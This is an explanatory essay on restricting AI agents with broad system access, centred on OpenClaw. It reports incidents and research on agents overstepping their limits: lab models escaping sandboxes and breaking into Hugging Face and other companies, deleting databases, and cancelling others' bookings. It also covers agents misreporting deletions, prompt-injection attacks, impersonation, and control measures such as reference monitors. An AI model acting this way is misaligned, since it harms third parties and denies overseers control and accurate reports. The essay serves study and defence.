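# Should the deployment of AI agents with broad system access be restricted?

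## Agents with shell and network access, and the people around them

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan and take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only writes text. Those actions range from moving an email to a folder to running any command the computer will accept. Since late 2025, private users and companies have kept such agents running day and night on their own machines, with passwords and accounts attached, and some of the agents have deleted data or entered systems they had no right to enter. People disagree about who should answer for that harm, and about whether the law or a profession should restrict the deployment of agents with broad system access. Broad system access means command-line control, stored passwords or an open network connection that reach well beyond what the task requires.

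There is no settled line between an advanced assistant and an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to the one above. It reports a two-week laboratory trial in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents, and it places those agents at level 2 on a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). A level 2 agent sends emails, runs commands and manages files by itself. A level 3 agent must also reliably notice when a task exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. Newer models have since replaced the two used in the trial, so the rating may be out of date.

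The trial ran on OpenClaw, the best-known program of this kind. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. It had four earlier names and, according to *Agents Unleashed*, became popular in late January 2026 after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. By 15 February, it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reported about 388,000 stars by 26 August, along with 81,000 forks, which are copies that people make to change the code. Stars are bookmarks, however, and don't measure use. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit behind the project since July 2026, has claimed 4.5 million new "claws" every week without explaining how it counts them, and many may be trial installations that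 people soon drop.

OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026 and said it included more than 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors, roughly half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. The release simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people share one agent's work in progress. The simpler installation matters for the dispute because it opens the software to people who could not have set it up before. Further releases have followed, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) in October.

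### From a request to a command

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs surrounding software, called the framework, to open a file or send a message. Suppose a parent uses a chat app to ask an OpenClaw agent to sort the mailbox and pick out what the school wants this week. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* give the technical details of the sequence outlined below.

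1. The gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine, receives the message, converts it to a standard form and assigns it to a conversation. It handles one run per conversation at a time, since two at once could produce conflicting actions.
2. The framework assembles the text that the model will read: general instructions, a short list of the skills available, files that describe the agent and its user, and the conversation so far.
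3. The framework sends all of this to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the same machine. The model returns text. That text is either a reply for the parent or a request to use a tool, for example to list the unread messages.
4. If the model has requested a tool, the framework carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the whole again. A full mailbox may take dozens of such rounds. They end when the model returns a plain reply or when time runs out, which by default takes 48 hours.
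5. The framework delivers the reply and saves the conversation.

When an agent deletes an email, one organisation's model generates the command, another organisation's software carries it out, and the account belongs to the user.

In step 2, the model reads some text that the agent wrote earlier. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files, one for lasting facts and a log for each day. As Shapira and colleagues describe, the agent can edit these files and the file that holds its operating instructions. After a month of use, its behaviour may differ from what the user set up.

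Some runs begin without a message. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and act on anything that needs attention. Users can also schedule jobs for a fixed time, such as a summary at seven each morning. Both mechanisms worked badly in the trial, and at least in early 2026, an agent's actions could usually be traced to a human message. Scheduled jobs often failed to start, and the agents mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions even when the owners had told them to work alone. An upgrade halfway through fixed some faults, but the researchers still saw no sustained independent work without explicit instructions.

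### One mailbox, three levels of permission

What the loop can do depends on which tools the user switches on and which account the commands run under. Sorting a mailbox is a good test. The announcement of version 2.0 suggests a very similar first project, in which the agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and sends an alert when homework is due.

At the lowest level, the agent gets a mail tool and an access token, a kind of limited password, that lets it read messages and move them between folders. It can misfile a message or miss a deadline, but it cannot delete the archive or write to the school, because the mail server rejects any request the token does not cover, whatever text the model produces. The contents of the mailbox still go to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs at home.

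Shell access lets the agent run any command that the account in use may run. The agent can write a script that sorts ten years of mail in a minute. It can also read the tax returns in the next folder, copy passwords that other programs have saved there, and delete any of these files. Disabling the agent's tools for writing and editing files does not make the shell read-only, according to *Exec tool*, OpenClaw's manual page for the shell. Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. They ran their agents on rented virtual machines, where an owner can give the agent one service at a time, such as read-only access to a calendar.

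At the highest level the agent also has two separate powers, administrator rights and an open network connection. Administrator rights let it go beyond the user's account to open other people's files on the same computer, change security settings and erase the logs that would show what happened. Sorting mail requires none of this, except perhaps once, to install a mail program. The task also requires only a connection to the mail server, but an open connection lets the agent download code, log in to other systems with stored credentials and send out what it has read. Most harm to outsiders depends on this connection, since damage confined to the laptop, such as wiping it, mainly hurts its owner.

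People grant agents higher levels of access because the agents can then do more for them. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Steinberger told GitHub that he finds it hard to balance convenience against safe defaults, and users complained when the project tightened the restrictions on an agent's workspace.

Under least privilege, an old rule in security engineering, a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The mail tool with its narrow token is an example. When a task does need a shell, a sandbox can help. This is an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach, and here it would hold the mail and little else. OpenClaw has a sandbox but leaves it off by default.

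Both precautions matter more for agents than for ordinary software because of prompt injection, which is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The framework combines the user's request, the memory files and the contents of the emails into one body of text, and the model cannot reliably tell which sentences in it it should follow. A mailbox is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can put text there. Krebs on Security cites a warning by Willison that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A mail-sorting agent with permission to send email has all three.

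### The parties

Six roles recur in arguments about responsibility.

| Role | Who fills it | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The organisation that trains the language model and supplies it | The model's training and built-in refusals |
| Framework developer | Whoever writes the software that connects the model to tools, memory and accounts | The tools on offer, the default settings, the approval prompts |
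| Skill author | Whoever writes a reusable set of instructions or code for a particular job | What the agent reads and runs when it does that job |
| Deployer | The person or organisation that sets the agent running and grants its permissions | The machine, the accounts, the sandbox |
| Person giving an instruction | Anyone whose message the agent acts on | The request |
| Third party | Anyone affected who neither deployed the agent nor agreed to its use | Usually nothing |

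In a household, the deployer is often also the person giving instructions, and may be the skill author as well. All Things Open says users can download skills from the public registry ClawHub, write their own, or describe what they want and let the agent create the skill. In the last case, it is hard to name an author other than the deployer.

The roles of model supplier and framework developer also overlap. OpenAI supplies models that OpenClaw agents can use, gives money to the OpenClaw Foundation and employs Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions about the framework. The framework developer is also hard to identify. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew described a project maintained by volunteers. The foundation has since hired ten full-time staff, but hundreds of outside contributors wrote parts of version 2.0, and some of the changes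 the project has accepted came from people who are not programmers and used an agent to write them.

Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the deployer gave it. The developers therefore support use by one owner, or by a team whose members trust one another, and advise separate installations for anyone else. They write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." If a family shares an agent, a teenager's message can set off the same commands as a parent's. Someone can also instruct the agent through an injected email, even though they have no right to do so.

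Third parties can include the owners of the computers an agent runs on. Krebs on Security reported that a tampered update to Cline, a coding assistant, installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Those owners were third parties because the attacker had deployed the agent. Other third parties encounter an agent only through its output. Willison (2026) relayed the case of a volunteer software maintainer who rejected an agent's code and then found a blog post attacking him.

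### What a system permits and what someone asked for

An agent's permissions are the actions a system will carry out for its account. Its delegated scope is what somebody asked it to do, within the limits a sensible listener would assume. A request to sort a mailbox does not cover emptying it, although an agent with a shell may be able to do so without being blocked.

An agent's scope is often limited only by instructions in the model's input. According to Krebs on Security, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it mass-deleted her inbox anyway. No permission setting enforced her instruction.

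OpenClaw's developers make a similar distinction when they sort reports of security flaws. They may treat a prompt injection as a vulnerability if it gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Otherwise, they close the report without action. So if a deployer lets an agent read files and send email, and a stranger's email induces it to send out tax returns, the software has no flaw by this standard. The deployer never asked the agent to send them and may disagree.

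When an agent acts over the internet, the permissions on other people's systems matter too. TechSpot (2026) recalled an Australian man who had asked his assistant to make a booking for him. Willison (2026) reproduced the agent's report, in which the agent said it had cancelled the place of the first person on a gym's waiting list, moving its owner from fourth to third. The booking site permitted the cancellation, but the gym had presumably never meant to let one customer cancel another's place, and the person who lost it had not agreed. A system can allow an action without anyone with authority having consented to it. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, keeping to its assigned job but getting around a block to finish it.

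Such cases raise the questions of who should be held responsible for the harm and whether the law or professional standards should restrict the deployment of agents with broad system access.

Deciding who is liable for damage done by an agent does not settle whether agents should be restricted. Even if every court held deployers liable for whatever their agents do, the gym customer would not sue over a place on a waiting list, a victim abroad might never learn whose agent it was, and a student with a laptop could not pay for a hospital's lost records. A government might want restrictions for those cases even under the liability rule it likes best. Restrictions don't settle liability either. China limited the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks in March 2026, but a rule of that kind, which keeps agents out of certain offices, doesn't determine who pays when one does damage elsewhere.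 The right party to restrict may also differ from the right party to hold liable. A regulator could have good reason to order a framework off the market because thousands of people run it carelessly, even though the careless deployer ought to pay in each case. The two questions are still connected, because a deployer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to limit the agent without being told to. The case for a ban is therefore weaker when liability works well in practice.

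## What such agents have done wrong, and how often

How strictly to restrict agents depends partly on what they have done wrong and how often. Some of the evidence comes from a laboratory trial in which researchers set out to make agents fail. The rest comes from model providers' disclosures and from users whose agents deleted their data or did things the users had not asked for.

### A trial designed to produce failures

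In the *Agents of Chaos* trial, Shapira and colleagues gave each agent an email account, a place on a Discord chat server and unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tried to get each agent to do things its owner would not have wanted. Over two weeks, they found at least ten significant security breaches.

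The paper presents eleven main cases. In the first, an agent wiped its own mail setup to protect a stranger's secret. In other cases, agents exposed private information. A researcher with no authority over one agent got it to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent managed the mailbox of a fictional man, where the team had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. The agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number, but when the stranger asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number still in it.

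Impersonation did more damage. One agent believed a researcher who posed as its owner, though it had detected the same pretence earlier. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions and gave the researcher administrative control. In a follow-up after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner got an agent to email a false accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list, and worried replies arrived within minutes.

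Some of the cases sound worse than they were. Two agents told to keep answering each other did so for at least nine days, but they used only about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), roughly the length of a short novel. Agents also left background programs running on the owner's server with nothing to stop them, which was a more lasting problem. In one of the eleven cases, an agent that had learned to download research papers taught another agent to do it, which wasn't a failure.

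In five other cases the agents resisted, at least in the end. One rejected every attempt to plant instructions in the material it read, including more than a dozen variations on a single approach. Others refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored messages. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, but they checked the story by asking the same account the impostor supposedly controlled. In the last case, two agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, received the same request to move a file. One complied, and the other refused and then warned it.

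Eleven failures in sixteen cases don't amount to a failure rate of 69%. The same model failed on one occasion and not on another when given the same request, and the team did not record every unsuccessful attack. Several researchers had tried impersonation without success before one got through. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. An attacker who can try as often as he likes also loses very little from each unsuccessful attempt.

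### Break-ins during the laboratories' own tests

The agents in the trial did most of their damage on machines set aside for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack computers. It had switched off some safeguards and put the agents in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents got out onto the internet on 8 July and searched for material to help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 units of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, which never went into use.

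Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own models until 20 July, and it disclosed this the next day.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

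Nine days after OpenAI went public, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

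In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it worked out that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

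Anthropic changed its explanation of these events. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model barely changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models, biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justified continuing) and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

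The new explanation matters for the dispute about restriction because closing the open connection would not remove a tendency to carry on recklessly, which may show up wherever someone deploys the model. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct an attack. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but it has engaged METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the incidents.

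Other organisations have had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a 4 August report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

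OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in their released products, and they had asked the models to hack something. The intrusions show what the models can do, but they are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

### Smaller incidents at the same companies

Some later disclosures are closer to everyday use, because the agents used ordinary websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers testing and the company's own work with Claude. Models ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and ranked them well below the four break-ins.

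Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nobody lost money or data, but a false tip can waste detectives' time and distress a victim's family.

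OpenAI has had its own smaller incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent got into restricted health-spending data on an Australian government portal, and the company did not tell the government until 10 September (Cross, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, 2026). It later apologised. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki, which stayed secret for weeks (Euronews, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). Reuters reported the takeover, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). In another 53 cases, which OpenAI did disclose, agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms (Mawson, *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, 2026).

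### Ordinary use

Outside laboratories, the best-documented accidents are deletions. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor misread a routine task at PocketOS, which makes management software for rental businesses. It deleted the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

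The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes a similar account by the owner of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. A coding agent wiped the platform's systems, along with two and a half years of homework and projects and the automatic backup snapshots. The hosting company helped restore the data in about 24 hours, after the owner had paid for a higher level of support. The owner blamed the accident on relying too heavily on the agent. In both cases the agent had access to the backups as well as the data, so a single mistake deleted both.

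Private users have also reported agents doing things they hadn't asked for. An Australian asked only for a booking, but the agent cancelled another customer's place at a fitness class. The news agency AFP reported in February 2026 that a student in California found his agent had set up a dating profile for him and begun screening matches without his asking. The harm in such cases is small, but it can fall on people who never chose to use an agent.

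At the end of January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach. Exposed installations like these are sometimes counted alongside incidents, but the scan didn't measure how many outsiders got in or what they did.

### What the counts support

By early October 2026, when Mawson wrote about it, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Other counts are far higher. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) began with 3,754 records in two public repositories, retrieved 979 that might concern agents, and kept 695 after removing duplicates and screening out entries such as marketing claims and speculative systems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases of damage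 that involved no attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it has a commercial interest in reporting many cases.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as an agent and what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unresolved both when an incident begins and ends and whether a repeated failure should count once or many times. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and Anthropic counted this as one incident. If OpenAI's 53 image uploads were counted separately, they would outnumber all the entries in the Vienna database.

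Even with an agreed total number of incidents, calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents were running, for how long and with what access. Thirty incidents would be one per thousand agents if there were 30,000 agents, and one per million if there were 30 million. The published figures for OpenClaw are too unreliable to tell which is closer.

Anthropic's search of its own records is unusual because it includes the total number of runs searched, which allows a rate to be calculated, but that rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model runs and found seven in which Claude had broken into outside systems. That is about one in 69 million, but the vast majority of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking exercises in which the model might have got online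 found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. None of these figures measures the rate for agents doing ordinary jobs with the usual safeguards on, which is what a deployer would want to know.

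The counts also miss incidents that nobody noticed or that those responsible kept quiet. Anthropic missed the January break-in in its first search and found it only in August. The German wiki might never have appeared in any database if Reuters had not reported on it. Companies that deploy agents may notice even fewer incidents. Cross cites a survey by the security company Salt Security in which only 12.5% of organisations could consistently trace everything an agent had done, from the first instruction to the final output.

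Publicly reported incidents are an uneven sample. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list with severity grades, draws 21 entries from Anthropic's system cards, which the company publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the two companies by these counts would penalise the one that publishes more. The list's compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or never reported. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts reports from the AI Incident Database, warns that voluntary reporting biases its data.

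Surveys, by contrast, can overstate the problem. In a Salt Security survey, 49.8% of security and technology professionals reported a confirmed or suspected unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. The figure doesn't separate confirmed cases from suspicions, or a misplaced file from a lost database. It also counts the people who answered yes, so it doesn't measure how many unauthorised actions agents took.

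Agents from several companies have deleted data, leaked it and entered systems they had no right to enter. The incident totals are best treated as rough minimums. They don't show whether agents are becoming safer, because the number of agents and the attention they attract have both changed over the period. They also don't show whether agents are worse than the people who would otherwise do the work. Employees delete databases too, and a fair comparison would need the number of accidents per task for both.

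### Error, manipulation and overreach

A count of incidents also doesn't show what caused them, and different causes need different remedies. General repositories may describe how an agent failed, but they don't require contributors to record it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a register that would require this and would mark a detail as missing when the sources don't supply it.

An agent makes an error when it tries to do what someone asked and gets it wrong. The deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club seem to have been errors. Either backups that the agent could not reach or an account without permission to delete would have limited the damage, and deployers can arrange both without waiting for a better model.

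In manipulation, an outsider gets the agent to act against its deployer's wishes. Most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* were of this kind. The remedies are to check who is giving an instruction and to limit what the agent will do for strangers. There is also a human wrongdoer to pursue, if that person can be identified.

An agent overreaches when it exceeds its delegated scope to complete its task, without anyone having misled it. The clearest example is the intrusion at Hugging Face by agents that had escaped OpenAI's sandbox. Hugging Face could not have prevented it by setting the agents' permissions, because the agents were not its own. Preventing overreach depends mainly on how the provider trains the model and how well the operator isolates and monitors it.

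Some incidents have more than one cause. Opus 4.7 erred when it mistook a real company for its fictional target, and it overreached when it attacked without checking whether it had permission. In Anthropic's re-runs, the model was much less likely to go ahead when given extra clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have helped. Nobody asked for the false murder tip, but the testers had sent a model to carry out invented tasks on live websites.

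The way people gathered the evidence also affects which causes appear in it. The researchers in the trial set out to attack the agents, so they mostly found manipulation. The laboratories gave their models hacking exercises and found overreach. Owners notice at once when a database disappears, so errors dominate the reports from ordinary use. None of the everyday incidents above involved an outsider manipulating an agent, but that is weak evidence that such manipulation is rare, because an owner whose agent sends their tax returns to a stranger may never find out.

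## Whether the insecurity can be engineered away

The case for taking insecure agents out of use is stronger if nobody can secure them than if their developers haven't done so yet. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar distinction among the failures in their trial. They call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably remove it, and fundamental if removing it may take a different kind of design. They add that the distinction is not clean, and that one failure can have both contingent and fundamental layers.

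The agent that wiped its own mail setup to protect a stranger's secret lacked a tool for deleting a single email, which is easy to fix. But it also treated losing the whole setup as acceptable to protect the secret, and it reported the secret deleted when the data was still recoverable. A delete tool might have saved the mail setup, but it would not have fixed the agent's poor judgment or its inaccurate reporting.

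Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to poor judgement. Agents lack a reliable picture of whom they serve, so they tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently or recently. The agents in the trial also took actions suited to level 4 of the autonomy scale with only a level 2 understanding, and the researchers doubt that better software around the model would close that gap. Better training of the model might still close it. Prompt injection is harder to fix through training. Shapira and colleagues call it "a structural feature, not a fixable bug", and it follows from how language models process text, so newer models have it too.

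### One stream of text

The user's request and a stranger's email reach the model in one stream of tokens. The framework can put markers around the email to label it as untrusted, and the provider can train the model to disregard instructions between such markers. This training makes the model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't rule it out. Willison summarises research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted input even when markers separate the two.

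Database software had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data through separate inputs, so that whatever a customer types as a name never runs as a command. Developers can't fully separate the two in agents, because what an agent reads is supposed to influence what it does. If a parent asks an agent to handle the school's requests, the school's email has to change what the agent does next.

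Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to well over half, depending on the task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat cites figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. When it used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some attacks probably succeeded quickly while others almost always failed, so the single-attempt average understates the danger from an attacker who has found one that works.

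Providers have since reported better results. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. In October, OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol's resistance at 99.99% for direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% for indirect attempts, which reach the agent inside material it reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure means that about one in 35 test attacks succeeded. The failure rate per email would be lower, since most emails aren't attacks, but an attacker can send many.

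Outside tests also find that the problem persists. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, recorded successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, but a single successful attack is enough to show that one exists. The laboratories don't treat the problem as solved either. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked with staff from British and American government institutes to analyse a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

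A model that is easily misled makes the whole system insecure only if the system carries out whatever the model requests. If the agent's mail token does not permit deletion, the system is secure in that respect, because the server will refuse to delete the archive even when an email has misled the model into requesting it. The harder question is how much useful work an agent can do when software outside the model decides which actions are allowed.

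### What the defences guarantee

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish fixed controls from training that makes a model harder to fool. For agents, the controls include sandboxing, least privilege, human approval and transaction logs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defences rarely make the whole system secure, partly because each guarantees only something specific.

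A sandbox guarantees that a program inside it can't touch anything outside, provided whoever built it left no hole. OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July, and a configuration mistake left Anthropic's hacking exercises connected to the internet. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to escape in controlled tests. That improves the model but doesn't strengthen the sandbox. A sandbox also doesn't protect the data a deployer puts inside it, so an isolated mail agent can still delete the mail, or leak it if allowed to send messages.

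Narrow permissions can give a firmer guarantee, as the mail token does. An expiry date limits how long a stolen or forgotten credential works, but it does little to prevent a fast mistake like the one the agent at PocketOS made in nine seconds.

Requiring approval for high-impact actions guarantees that a person has agreed to them only if the framework enforces the requirement. Summer Yue's instruction to confirm first was only text in the model's input, which the framework did not enforce. People also approve actions without checking them. Since agents sometimes misreport what they have done, an approval prompt should show the command itself, not just the agent's description of it.

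Logs and undo don't prevent harmful actions. A log helps establish what happened only if the agent can't alter it, so it has to be kept where even an agent with administrator rights can't reach it. Undo can restore deleted files if the agent can't reach the backups, but it can't reverse a disclosure, such as a tax return sent to a stranger.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tells developers how to combine such measures against prompt injection. Until research allows agents to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta holds, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session:

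- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs";
- **B:** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data";
- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally".

A new session starts with an empty context, so nothing the model read earlier carries over. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must validate what it does.

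Meta gives the example of a mail agent with all three properties and offers several ways to bring it within the rule, though each takes away something the owner probably wanted. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, send messages only to trusted recipients, or send them only after a person has checked the draft.

The rule addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection. It permits B and C together, so an agent that reads only its owner's files can delete its owner's database without breaking the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. Meta also concedes that the rule suits some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person to approve each step is disruptive or ineffective. Many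 people run OpenClaw as a background agent.

### Limiting the authority an agent can pass on

Agents often give part of a job to another agent, which may inherit more authority than its part requires. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a system in which authority can only shrink at each handover, and proved limits on what such a system can do.

The user's request becomes a grant that records who holds the authority, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the operations and destinations allowed, and how many more times the authority may be handed on. When an agent passes work to a helper agent, the helper's grant may narrow these terms but never widen them. A program outside the model, called a reference monitor, checks every action that would move data and refuses it if it breaks any term of the grant or if the user has cancelled any grant in the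 chain.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and the agent delegates the formatting to a helper agent. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract to send its terms to an outside address. The helper is permitted to send data only to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer even if the model tries to follow the instruction.

The first grant contains only what the user authorised, and no later grant can add anything. As long as every transfer goes through the monitor, the rules prevent a helper from sending data to a destination outside the original grant, giving another agent more authority than the helper itself has, or continuing after the user cancels.

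A monitor that doesn't check the content of messages can't prevent a leak through a channel that the agent is authorised to use and outsiders can read. The monitor bases its decision only on the holder, the purpose, the operation, the data labels, the destination and the chain of grants. It must allow harmless messages through such a channel, or the agent can't do its job. It will therefore also allow a message that contains a secret if all those terms are the same.

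The tests matched the proof. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, through five kinds of office work. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. With the monitor on, the model still completed all 45 unattacked tasks. Models this small are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against the best ones, but the monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

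Checking the content as well closes the remaining gap, but it also blocks legitimate work. In a separate test with scripted agents, a filter that recognised the planted secret stopped every leak but let the agents finish only 20% of their legitimate tasks, because it couldn't distinguish an improper disclosure from one the job required.

The guarantee also depends on the first grant being right. When the researchers added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked as designed. The monitor also controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent with an open network connection and a shell could send data by another route, so Tran-Truong and colleagues say deployers must restrict network access too. So an agent with broad system access gets little benefit from the proof until its deployer removes some of that access.

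### Exceeding an assignment without an attack

DelegateGuard deals with outsiders who try to misuse an agent's authority. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied agents that nobody had attacked. Two agents using the same model shared a system, and each had a written assignment naming the resources it was responsible for. Their permissions were broader than their assignments, so each could interfere with the other's work. Kanchi counted a violation whenever an agent used those permissions to change something assigned to the other.

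In the main experiment, each agent had to prepare a software release before a shared deadline. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether the list of available actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether that list stated what the interference would achieve. The tool for interfering was available in every condition, even when the list omitted it. Under competition, an agent's reward was 50 plus half the difference between its score and its rival's. An agent on 0 with a rival on 100 received a reward of 0, but if it wrecked the rival's release, both scores were 0 and its reward rose to 50.

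The table gives the number of runs with a violation, out of 52 for each model in each condition.

| Condition | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference not listed (all four conditions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
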